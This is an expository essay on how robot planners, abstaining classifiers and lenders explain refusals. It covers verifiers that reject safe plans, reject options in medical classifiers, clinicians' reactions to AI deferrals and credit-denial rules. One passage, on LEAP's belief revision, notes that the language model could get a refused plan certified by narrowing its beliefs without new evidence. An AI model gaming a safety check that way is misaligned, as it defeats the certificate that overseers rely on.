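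Other software makes this distinction too. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) search a neural network for pairs of people whom it treats differently because of a trait such as race. They report a run that reaches its time limit as inconclusive, and count the network as free of such pairs only if the search was exhaustive and the encoding of the network was exact.

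In the third outcome, the solver finds a plan but the verifier cannot certify it. The verifier calculates a lower bound for each requirement, and a negative bound means the plan has no certificate, not that it would fail. LEAP can then sample scenes from the beliefs and report in how many the plan meets every requirement. The operator decides in advance whether the robot may act on a good enough estimate or only on a certificate.

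### Why a sound checker can reject a safe plan

A checker is sound if every plan it certifies meets the requirements, given its assumptions. A sound checker may still reject other plans that meet the requirements. LEAP's verifier uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1 instead of at 0, because it treats the two x's as if they could have different values.

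Suppose a 10 cm cup stands on a table whose height is between 70 and 72 cm, and the gripper needs at least 9 cm between the table and the rim. The rim is then between 80 and 82 cm high. The checker subtracts the table's range from the rim's and gets a gap of 8 to 12 cm, so it can't confirm the 9 cm minimum, even though the gap is 10 cm at any table height.

A developer can rewrite the formula so that the table's height cancels out, or split the height range and check each part. The calculated gap is 9 to 11 cm both for a table between 70 and 71 cm high and for one between 71 and 72 cm, so the plan passes. Splitting takes much more computation when many quantities are uncertain, since halving the ranges of ten quantities gives 1,024 combinations to check.

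The checker may also be right to reject a plan, because the robot's beliefs include scenes in which the plan would fail. The sample scenes help to show whether the checker is right or too cautious. If the plan fails in some of them, the robot probably needs better estimates. If it passes in all of 1,000 samples, either the arithmetic is too cautious or the dangerous scenes are rare. A 95% confidence interval for the share of dangerous scenes would still reach about 0.4%, so the samples cannot replace a certificate where a rare failure would be serious.

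Fan and colleagues found unnecessary rejections when they checked recordings of robots at work against the requirements for those tasks. The check rejected 58 recordings. Video was available for 28 of these, and in all 28 the robot had succeeded. In one, the recorded position of the wrist jumped 20.4 cm between two frames while the camera picture stayed the same. The jump exceeded the limit of 10 cm in a third of a second, so the check rejected a good movement because its record was faulty.

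Too little data caused other rejections. Some tasks involved putting several objects into a container whose size was not in the records, so the team estimated that size from earlier recordings. For one task, the check accepted 66.7% of new recordings when the estimate was based on three earlier recordings and 98.0% when it was based on 100.

### LEAP's results

Fan and colleagues tried three tasks on a real robot arm that each involved putting a ball into a bowl and then the bowl onto a plate. LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts, while the language model GPT-6 Astra completed 5 when choosing the arm's movements directly.

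The team also recorded 30 attempts in which a person steered the arm, half of them successful, and asked both systems to predict the results before the arm repeated the movements. LEAP predicted all 30 correctly, so it rejected none of the 15 successful attempts. That is encouraging, but 15 cases are too few to rule out a wrongful rejection rate as high as 18%. GPT-6 Astra predicted only 2 of the 30 correctly. Guessing would have got about 15, so the model's predictions were nearly always reversed, which makes it a strange baseline.

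LIBERO-PRO is a simulated benchmark that changes familiar scenes so that memorized movements fail. On 200 of its problems, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 48.0% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 61.5% when it wrote requirements for LEAP. Letting LEAP observe the scene again and make one new plan corrected 67 of the 77 failures, raising the success rate to 95.0%. The instruction was the same both times, so those 67 failures came from what the robot perceived, planned or did on the first attempt.

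LEAP also succeeded in 90.1% of trials on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and in 73.8% of 420 trials on RoboDojo, which tests two-armed robots. The best earlier scores were 85.6% and 70.2%. On RoboDojo, the robot carried out only plans with a full Lean proof, and a refusal counted as a failure. The score therefore doesn't distinguish dropping an object from refusing to move. Anyone judging LEAP's safety would want separate figures for failed attempts and refusals.

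### A door that someone might close

A task can also fail because of what happens while the robot is working. In *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2013), Raman and Kress-Gazit study software that generates a robot's controller from written rules. They call a task unsatisfiable if the robot cannot complete it no matter what happens in its environment, and unrealizable if at least one environment that the rules allow can prevent the robot from completing it.

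Suppose a robot has to keep patrolling two rooms. If a solid wall separates them, the task is unsatisfiable. If the rooms share a door that someone might close and the robot can't open, the task is satisfiable but unrealizable. The robot might patrol successfully for years, but no controller can guarantee that it will.

If a wall blocks the robot, the user has to change the task or the building, but if a door does, the user can also add the assumption that it stays open. The software can then generate a controller, but the controller's guarantee no longer holds once someone closes the door. Raman and Kress-Gazit warn that flawed assumptions about the environment can produce a controller that does nothing. For instance, if the assumptions contradict each other, no environment satisfies them, so any controller meets the specification, including one that does nothing.

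An unrealizable task is hard to explain with a list of rules, because the rules may be compatible in most situations. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore turn the explanation into a game in which the user plays the robot and the software plays the environment. A later version of the game uses the instructions "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen." The software moves the person being followed into the kitchen, and when the user tries to follow, it shows which instruction forbids the move. The user can then remove the ban or add the assumption that the person will stay out of the kitchen.

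### Tracing the failure to an instruction

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that takes instructions in ordinary English and explains which of them it cannot carry out. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues, 2015) extends the system and describes the method in detail. The system translates each sentence into logical formulas and records which sentence each formula came from. If the task is unsatisfiable, a solver finds a minimal set of formulas that cannot all hold, which is the logical counterpart of an IIS. The system then looks up the sentences those formulas came from.

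In one example, a hospital robot gets four instructions. It must keep its camera on at all times, keep the camera off in restricted areas, avoid the lounge, and start in the central hall, which is restricted. The system lists all four as the cause. The lounge ban and the starting location matter too, though most people would probably blame only the two camera rules. If the lounge were allowed, the robot could turn on its camera as it moved there from the hall, because the lounge is unrestricted. If it could start in the closet, it could stay there with the camera on.

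The explanation covers one goal at a time. For example, another robot has to carry meals to six patient rooms without entering public rooms, which include the central hall. The system explains only why the robot can't deliver to the first room, so a user who solved that problem might find others.

The feedback on the camera rules also leaves out the map. The four instructions conflict only because the hall does not lead directly into the closet or the kitchen, the other unrestricted rooms. If the map had left out a real door between them, the instructions would be fine, but the user would see only the instructions and probably change one of them.

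### Excuses and unreachable subgoals

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) keeps the goal fixed and defines an "excuse" as a small change to the starting situation that would make a plan possible. A robot that can't tidy the kitchen table might say that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. The idea came from work on a household robot whose camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table, which left the planner without a plan. An excuse in that case might be that the robot could fetch the cup if there were a cup on the table. A user who can see the cup would then know that the camera had missed it.

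Many excuses are usually possible. Suppose a robot has to enter a locked room whose key is in a second locked room. The robot could succeed if the first door were unlocked, but it could also unlock that door itself if it could reach the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore prefer an excuse that explains why the key is out of reach, such as the locked second door. They also reject excuses with unnecessary changes, and among the good ones they look for the one whose changes demand the least.

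The choice of costs affects which excuse the user hears. In the experiments, supplying a missing fact cost half as much as changing a fact the robot already had, which favors saying that the robot lacks information over saying that its information is wrong. The program usually found an excuse within seconds, but finding the lowest-cost one could take much longer. For one delivery problem, finding it took 1,760 seconds instead of one second and reduced the cost from 5.5 to 4.5.

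Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* that an excuse may not be enough for someone to understand the problem. They instead name a step that every plan needs but the robot cannot achieve. In their example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, but the operator's map does not show the rough ground around the rock. The explanation adds the missing fact that the rover cannot cross this ground, and identifies reaching the rock as the step this makes impossible.

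The method finds such an explanation by starting with simplified versions of the task in which a plan exists and adding details until no plan is possible. It then takes the steps that every plan in a simpler version needed and finds the first one that has become impossible. The explanation can be much shorter than a full description of the task. On a set of satellite problems, explanations averaged 6 pieces of information, compared with 43.6 in the full description.

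*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to tasks that mix separate steps with continuous change, by looking for points that any plan would have to pass through. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), which includes the same approach, still calls explaining unsolvable tasks "largely open and understudied".

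### What people did better with an explanation

There is little evidence that these explanations help people fix a failed task. Göbelbecker and colleagues did not test excuses on users. Lignos and colleagues ran a user study, but it measured how often their system correctly interpreted people's commands (94.1% of 559) and did not test whether people understood the system's explanations.

Sreedharan and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred. Participants read a conversation in which one person explains to another why a delivery plan won't work. Of 39 people, 94.8% preferred a short explanation to a list of several failed plans. In a second study with 60 people, 75.4% preferred an explanation that included the unreachable step, and 44.2% wanted an example of a failed plan as well. No participant had to repair a plan, so the studies don't show whether the explanations helped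 them.

In a study described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), participants had a floor map with details missing and could ask for explanations that supplied those details. Most then judged correctly whether a robot's route was valid and as good as possible. However, the robot in this study had found a plan and was not refusing a task.

The best evidence is for explanations of which goals conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) compared people using a planning tool with and without such explanations and found signs that the explanations were useful. But the participants were six planning researchers who already knew the method, and Eifler and Hoffmann call the study preliminary.

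Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts among them. One group chose from fixed questions and got answers built from templates, while the other discussed the conflicts with a language model. The second group rated the explanations as more helpful, but its plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of a possible 27 compared with 20.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups received explanations because an earlier study had found that explaining conflicts works better than explaining nothing. Naming the conflict seems to help people plan, while discussing it seems mainly to make the help more pleasant to use.

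People who asked the language model more questions did make somewhat better plans. That may only mean that the more motivated participants asked more.

In the rover example and the floor-map study, the robot is right and the person is missing something. A user also needs to notice when the robot is the one missing something, and none of these studies tested whether users do.

### When the robot's beliefs are at fault

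Fan and colleagues give an example in which one belief changes and everything else stays the same. A robot arm has to lift a glass cup while keeping it upright. When the cup is empty, the arm can hold it by the rim, the handle or the side. Water doubles the estimated mass. To hold the full cup by the handle, the gripper would need 43 mm of contact on a bar only 23 mm long, and a rim grip would have to be 26 mm deep instead of 13 mm. Only the side grip remains. (The example is an illustration and not a fully verified run, since an operator chose some of the grips.)

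Now suppose that boxes on either side of the cup leave only the handle free, and that the cup is empty but looks full on camera. The robot would refuse to lift the cup, although lifting it by the handle would be safe. If it reported only that it can't lift the cup by the handle, the user would probably withdraw the request or move the boxes. A better report would be: "The handle is too short for a full cup. This cup looks full on camera, but the robot has not weighed it." The user could then look into the cup.

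The report can also include the mass at which the answer would change. The rim figures suggest the necessary contact grows in proportion to the mass. If that also holds for the handle, the handle grip works for a cup up to about 7% heavier than the empty one. The user then knows the cup has to be nearly empty, and that "about half full" is too heavy.

To check whether the robot's beliefs are the problem, the developer can replace each range with its most likely value and search again, much like setting a learner's margins to zero. If the search finds a plan, the ranges were probably too wide. For example, a cup may be on the left or the right of a table, with a good movement for each position but none that works for both. The robot then has to find out where the cup is before it plans, and it may only need to move its camera to do so.

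If the robot finds no plan, the developer can look for an excuse, the smallest change to the robot's beliefs that would make a plan possible. What to do next depends on the evidence for the belief that would change. If the excuse changes a mass that the robot only assumed, someone should weigh the object. But if the robot has just measured that mass on a good scale, the belief is probably right and the user has to change the request.

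Even a proof that no plan exists depends on the robot's beliefs about the scene. If its map wrongly shows a door as locked, the proof is correct for the map but not for the building. Certificates have the same weakness, and Fan and colleagues state that theirs do not cover whether the robot's beliefs include the true scene. A refusal should therefore list the beliefs it depends on, give the range, source and age of each, and mark those that nobody has checked.

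Changing the robot's beliefs can also get a plan approved without making it safer. After a refusal, LEAP lets the language model revise the beliefs but not the requirements that come from the instruction. The model therefore can't make the task easier, but it could get a refused plan certified by narrowing the mass range without new evidence. The system should accept a narrower range only if a new observation supports it, and should keep the old range on record. The same rule should apply when an impatient user, without looking, tells the robot that the cup is empty.

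## A classifier that declines to classify a case

When a learner returns No Solution Found (NSF), it puts no new model into use. A model already in use can also decline to classify individual cases. For example, a classifier that screens patients might diagnose most of them and pass the rest to a doctor. An explanation of NSF involves the constraints, the data and the search, but a doctor who takes over a case needs to know what makes that patient hard to classify.

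Researchers call this ability the reject option and usually trace it to C. K. Chow, who analyzed it in 1970. The classifier gives each input x a certainty score r(x) and returns no label if r(x) is below a threshold θ.

The threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake relative to the penalty for a rejection. Suppose a mistake has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of w. If the most likely label has probability p, using it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when p is below 1 − w. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, set w at 0.24 for most of their experiments, which gives a threshold of 0.76. On a set of heart disease records, their classifier was right 86% of the time when it had to label every record. With the reject option, it was right on 96% of the records it labeled, but it declined to label 42% of the full set.

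### Between two diseases, or unlike either

A low certainty score can mean that a case lies between known classes, or that it resembles nothing in the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls rejection in the first case ambiguity rejection and in the second novelty rejection. A doctor should respond differently to each, but some certainty scores don't distinguish them.

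Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, study one such score. Their classifiers store typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give a new case the class of the nearest prototype. The score is

r(x) = (d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊),

where d₊ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. It is zero when the two distances are equal, and it also approaches zero when both are very large.

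Suppose a blood marker is typically 10 in one disease and 20 in another. For a patient whose reading is 15.5, the squared distances from 10 and 20 are 30.25 and 20.25, and the score is 0.198. For a patient whose reading is 65, the squared distances are 3,025 and 2,025, and the score is again 0.198. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier declines both cases.

The patient at 15.5 could have either disease, so the doctor should order a test that separates them. That test may be useless for the patient at 65, who could have a third disease or a faulty blood sample. For this patient, the doctor should repeat the measurement and, if the reading is confirmed, consider other diseases. The classifier could show this difference by also reporting each reading's distance from the nearest typical value, which is 4.5 for the first patient and 45 for the second.

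### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

A classifier can be uncertain about even a familiar case for two reasons. Sharma and Bilgic distinguish conflicting-evidence uncertainty, where strong evidence supports both classes, from insufficient-evidence uncertainty, where little evidence supports either.

Suppose that a patient is as likely as not to have a disease before any tests. Each finding then multiplies the odds for or against it. If the findings for the disease multiply the odds by E₊ and the findings against it divide them by E₋, the probability of disease is E₊ / (E₊ + E₋). Two very different patients can both end up at 0.5:

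| Evidence | E₊ | E₋ | Probability of disease | Probability if the findings against it were an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Insufficient | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When the evidence conflicts, the doctor should recheck the existing results, because finding a mistake in one could settle the diagnosis. When there is little evidence, rechecking helps little and the doctor needs a new test. If the explanation gave only the probability, the doctor could not tell which situation applied.

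A case can provide too little evidence to classify even when it isn't novel. For example, a patient with a mild cough may resemble thousands of patients in the training data and still offer few clues about the cause.

The distinction between conflicting evidence and too little evidence also matters to developers. Sharma and Bilgic studied which uncertain cases a learner should ask people to label. Labels for cases with conflicting evidence helped the learner far more than labels for cases with little evidence or for uncertain cases chosen without regard to why they were uncertain. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* draws a similar distinction for neural networks between "vacuity", a lack of evidence, and "dissonance", a conflict of strong evidence.

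### Ways to explain a rejection

A **counterfactual explanation** of a rejection describes a change to the input that would have led the classifier to return a label. Artelt and colleagues look for the smallest such change. They measure its size by adding up the changes to all the features, which tends to leave most features unchanged. With the threshold at 0.3, the patient at 15.5 would have received a diagnosis at a reading of about 15.8, a tiny change that suggests a borderline case. The patient at 65 would have received one at about 47.6, a large change that suggests an unusual case.

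The counterfactual for the patient at 65 also reveals a flaw in the score. A reading of 47 is far outside the range of both diseases, but the classifier would confidently diagnose one of them. A doctor who saw this counterfactual would have reason to distrust some of the classifier's diagnoses. But the counterfactual is not a treatment goal, and someone who only wanted a label could misuse it by altering the input.

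An **"even if" explanation** gives a change that would not have made a difference. In 2022, Artelt and Hammer proposed such explanations for rejections. For the patient at 65, one would be "The classifier would have declined even if the reading had been 50." The doctor then knows that correcting a small measurement error wouldn't produce a diagnosis. According to Lenders and colleagues, the method works with any model but can take a lot of computation.

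Fernandes and Rocha instead look for the **smallest set of features that guarantees rejection**. If those features keep their current values, the classifier declines whatever values the others take. Suppose a model adds 4 times marker A, subtracts 4 times marker B and adds half of marker C, with each marker scaled from 0 to 1. It diagnoses the disease if the total is above 1, rules it out if the total is below −1, and declines in between. If A and B are both 0.9, they cancel, so the total stays between 0 and 0.5 for any value of C. Fixing only A or only B would not guarantee rejection, so the explanation is "A is 0.9 and B is 0.9."

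The explanation would name the same two markers whether A and B were both 0.9, which is strong evidence in opposite directions, or both 0.1, which is hardly evidence at all. A doctor who saw only the markers' names couldn't tell whether to recheck them or order another test, so the explanation should also include their values and the direction in which each one counts.

Fernandes and Rocha's method, MINABRO, finds the smallest set of features to hold fixed so that the highest total the other features could produce stays below the upper threshold and the lowest stays above the lower one. An accepted case has to stay on the right side of only one threshold, which probably explains why rejections usually need longer explanations.

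The method is fast, but its explanations can be very long. On ten data sets, it took between 1.5 and 167 milliseconds on average to explain a rejection, while an earlier exact method took between 0.24 and 65 seconds. For breast cancer records, two of the 30 features were enough. For a set of diabetes records, every rejection required all eight features, so the explanation was the whole record. For images of handwritten threes and eights, the explanations were too long to tell a reader much. They averaged 533 of the 784 pixels, and in one illustrated example, some of the 417 chosen pixels may lie outside the digit.

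One result also conflicts with the guarantee that the sets are as small as possible. MINABRO's explanations of rejections averaged 6.84 features on the heart disease data, while the earlier method's, which does not look for the smallest set, averaged 6.61. That should be impossible if both methods explained the same cases correctly.

### When the explanation is wrong

If a classifier is too uncertain to make a diagnosis, a doctor might reasonably doubt its explanation of that uncertainty. To test such explanations, Artelt and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the features in four data sets, three of them medical, and selected the cases that the classifier rejected because of the noise. A good explanation of these rejections should name the noisy features.

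On average, the counterfactuals included 96% to 100% of the noisy features for the prototype score described above, but only 45% to 72% for a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes. Artelt and colleagues attribute the missing features to their search for the fewest changes, which can leave out features that contributed to the rejection.

For a third score, based on class probabilities, the figures were 75% to 100%. They are less impressive than they look, because an explanation that lists almost every feature will include the noisy ones anyway. In a separate measurement, the counterfactuals for this score changed nearly all the features in some data sets, such as 12.7 of 13 for wine.

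Explanations were less reliable when the method had no access to the classifier's internals. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) explains a rejection by fitting a simple decision tree to many slight variations of the rejected case, each labelled by whether the classifier also rejects it. This works for any reject option, but in the noise test the tree's most important features included only 18% to 58% of the noisy ones. Counterfactuals computed from the tree included 4% to 50%.

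The tree can even give a different result from the classifier on the case it is supposed to explain. For one classifier trained on liver fibrosis data, the tree rejected only 31% of the cases that the classifier had rejected. A developer can check whether the tree also rejects the case and withhold the explanation if it doesn't.

In *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023) also explain a substitute model rather than the original. They train it to predict which cases the original will decline, then use Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. If the substitute predicts rejections from features that didn't cause them, the explanation will be wrong.

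Exact methods such as MINABRO avoid this problem because they work from the classifier's own formula. The heuristic method Anchors often gave an empty explanation in Fernandes and Rocha's tests, and did so for every rejected digit. But even an exact explanation shows only how the classifier computed the score, which may be a poor measure of doubt, as it is for a blood reading of 47.

A doctor can sometimes check an explanation directly. If the explanation attributes the refusal to a potassium reading, the doctor can repeat the measurement and run the classifier again. None of these teams tested whether their explanations help people make such checks, and Artelt and colleagues say a user study is still needed.

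### Declining because a prediction looks unfair

A classifier can be confident because it has learned a bias, so a reviewer may also need to see some of its confident predictions. Lenders and colleagues' Interpretable and Fair Abstaining Classifier (IFAC) declines some cases because it is uncertain and others because the prediction looks unfair, and it records which reason applies.

IFAC starts with an ordinary classifier and looks for groups that the classifier may treat unfairly. In one example, the classifier predicted a low income for 90% of women aged 60 to 69 who worked in sales, but for only 40% of other people that age who worked in sales. IFAC keeps such a pattern if the difference is statistically significant and most people outside the group get the opposite prediction.

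If a new case fits one of these patterns, IFAC compares it with similar individuals. In the main experiments it finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside that group. If the share with a high income differs by more than 30 percentage points, IFAC treats the prediction as unfair. It then checks the classifier's confidence, using separate thresholds for fair and unfair predictions:

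| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **No unfairness found** | Keep the prediction | Decline because of uncertainty |
| **Unfairness found** | Decline because of unfairness | Reverse the prediction |

In the example from sales, the classifier predicted a low income for one woman with a probability of 74%. Two thirds of the similar white men had high incomes, but none of the similar people outside that group did. The probability was high enough for IFAC to decline the prediction and pass the case to a person.

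The reviewer can see the pattern and the people used for comparison, and can judge whether the comparison was fair. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women in their thirties who worked in management. IFAC declined to predict a low income for either woman because of the same pattern. Many of the white men in one woman's comparison had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might decide the low prediction was justified. The men in the other woman's comparison matched her on education and hours, which gives the reviewer a good reason to override the prediction. If IFAC had reported only low confidence, the reviewer would not have known to look at the comparison.

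But the reviewer never sees the predictions that IFAC reverses. Lenders and colleagues justify the reversals by arguing that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. This follows only if bias has distorted the classifier's probabilities enough to change which outcome is more likely. Otherwise, if the classifier gives a low income a 55% chance and a high income 45%, low income is still the better prediction.

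The number of reversals depends on how many cases people can review. Suppose IFAC has to decide 80% of 1,000 cases, so it can decline 200, and 120 of its predictions look unfair. The user sets what share of the 200 may go to unfair predictions. At 100%, IFAC declines all 120 and can decline 80 uncertain cases as well. At 25%, it declines the 50 unfair predictions it is most confident in and reverses the other 70. The people whose predictions were reversed would have no reviewer to ask about the change.

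Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on income and criminal reoffending data, with the share at 100%. On the income data, a random forest classifier that decided every case was right 78% of the time. The rate at which it labeled high earners as low earners differed by 27 percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups. Declining only uncertain cases raised accuracy to 83% but widened this gap to 40 points. IFAC reduced the gap to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%.

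The benefit was smaller on the reoffending data. With a random forest, the gap between racial groups in the corresponding error rate was 10 points under IFAC and 13 when the classifier declined only uncertain cases. With XGBoost, another type of classifier, IFAC did not reduce the gap. The team did not test whether reviewers who saw IFAC's explanations made fairer decisions.

### What to tell the person who takes over

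The message that comes with a rejected case can change how a person decides it. Developers often overlook this when they estimate the benefit of a reject option, because they assume that people will decide the case as well as they would have without the classifier. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to judge whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had left the decision on all 80 photographs to a person. The team chose the photographs so that the system's own prediction was right for half of them.

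Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, and both the note and the prediction. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not test this.

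Showing people the AI's prediction reduced their accuracy. When the AI was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% with the other messages. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it. People and the AI tended to find the same photographs difficult, so people were often already unsure when they saw a wrong prediction. In this task, it was better to tell people that the AI had deferred without showing its prediction. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the result to hold for every task or level of expertise.

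A newer experiment found that a deferral message can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians decided three cases alone and then six with an AI system. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all its predictions. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

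These are the results for the conditions on which the AI deferred or would have deferred:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician sees the AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Clinician sees that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. In this setting, missing a treatment may be the more dangerous mistake. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so the order may have affected the comparison with those cases, though not the comparison between the two AI groups.

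Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean the patient did not have the condition. Everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this, which suggests that one explanation at the start is not enough. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used AI tools in their work, compared with 2 among those who had. But the group with AI experience was also older and included more physicians, so that experience may not explain the difference.

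Neither experiment told people why the AI had deferred, so we don't know whether a doctor would do better if told that a case was ambiguous or unlike the training data. A safer message in the hospital experiment might have been "The model gives no opinion on pneumonia. The patient may still have it." This would put the warning next to the decision, where a clinician is most likely to need it.

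## A credit applicant who is told why

A doctor who takes over a case from a classifier wants the right diagnosis, whatever it is. Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants it approved, and may use the bank's explanation to get it. If the bank says that the applicant owes too much, the applicant can pay off some of the debt, or move it to a relative's credit card until the bank has checked. Either change may get the loan approved, but moving the debt is gaming because, unlike paying it off, it doesn't make the applicant a better risk.

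Lenders therefore have a reason to disclose as little as they can. How little depends partly on the law.

### What lenders must disclose in late 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, give refused applicants a right to specific reasons. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, in the official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even those with no clear link to creditworthiness, such as "age of automobile". But the lender need not explain how a factor counted. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short or how long would have been enough.

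Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to list. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, and also a comparison with all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant's score has three parts:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Income | 10 | 15 | 20 |
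| Payment history | 12 | 14 | 24 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, this applicant lost the most points on length of residence and the fewest on payment history. Compared with all applicants, the order is reversed. Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore give this applicant different ideas of what to improve first, and both would be following the commentary.

In May 2022, the CFPB issued a circular telling lenders not to use algorithms so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In another circular, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons fitted. The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on May 12, 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025) that calls the withdrawal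 "not necessarily final". Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not concern denial notices. Liput's (2026) *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a "Circular 2026-03" that sounds much like the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. Liput may have confused the two, so a lender should check with the CFPB before relying on the column.

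Some states go further. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

The main European Union ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual one.

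Dun & Bradstreet had objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a firm that makes this objection must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the secret against the customer's rights. A member state cannot pass a law that always puts the secret first.

### Missing information as a reason

Regulation B also separates refusals for lack of information from refusals on the merits, much as the 2019 question separates scarce data from conflicting constraints. If the applicant has left out information that they could provide and the lender needs to decide, the lender may deny the application as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness, which asks for the information by a deadline. If the applicant replies late, the lender can require a new application. If the applicant never replies, the lender doesn't have to send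 further notice but still has to keep its records, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

The CFPB says that "incomplete application" is not an acceptable reason for refusing credit when the lender has enough information to decide. This rule is stricter than Li and Yu's label "insufficient evidence", which could also hide a high error rate.

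A 19-year-old who has never borrowed can submit a complete application and still have too short a credit history, which no extra document can fix. The CFPB's sample form has separate boxes for an incomplete application and for too few credit references. The distinction matters because an applicant can send a missing payslip tomorrow but may need a year to build a credit history.

When a lender's learner returns NSF, the old policy remains in force, so the reasons for a denial have to come from that policy. "We could not certify a fairer model" may be true, but it doesn't explain why this applicant was turned down.

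### A bar of 50 or a bar of 56

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to decision rules. In the standard model, from *Strategic Classification* (2016) by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, the lender announces a rule and applicants then decide whether to change what the lender sees.

Suppose there is one applicant at each whole-number score, and those with a true score of 50 or more are good risks. Each faked point takes 1 unit of money or trouble, and a loan is worth 6 units to the applicant. If the lender announces a cutoff of 50, applicants with true scores from 44 to 49 will fake a 50, and the lender will approve six bad risks. (The applicant at 44 breaks even, and we assume they go ahead.)

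The lender can respond by raising the bar to 56. An applicant at 49 would now have to fake seven points, and the loan is worth faking only six, so the bad risks give up. Applicants at 50 or more can still reach the bar, and the lender once again approves exactly the people it should.

But this accuracy now requires some qualified applicants to fake points. The six applicants from 50 to 55 have to fake between one and six points each, at a total cost of 21. The bad risks spent the same total when the bar was 50, so the higher bar has moved the cost of faking from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. The applicant at 50 spends 6 to get a loan worth 6, and an applicant at 53 who refuses to cheat gets no loan.

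The higher bar also works only if faking costs everyone the same. An applicant with a helpful accountant might pay only 0.5 per point and could then fake 12 points, so a bad risk at 44 could reach 56 and be approved. Someone who pays 2 per point could fake only three points, so the lender would lose good risks who score from 50 to 52.

### The case for secrecy

Applicants can't aim for a bar they don't know. Suppose the lender keeps the bar at 50 but doesn't announce it, and applicants believe it is 47. Applicants from 41 to 46 fake their way to 47 and still fail. Everyone at 50 or above gets a loan without faking anything, which is the best result so far.

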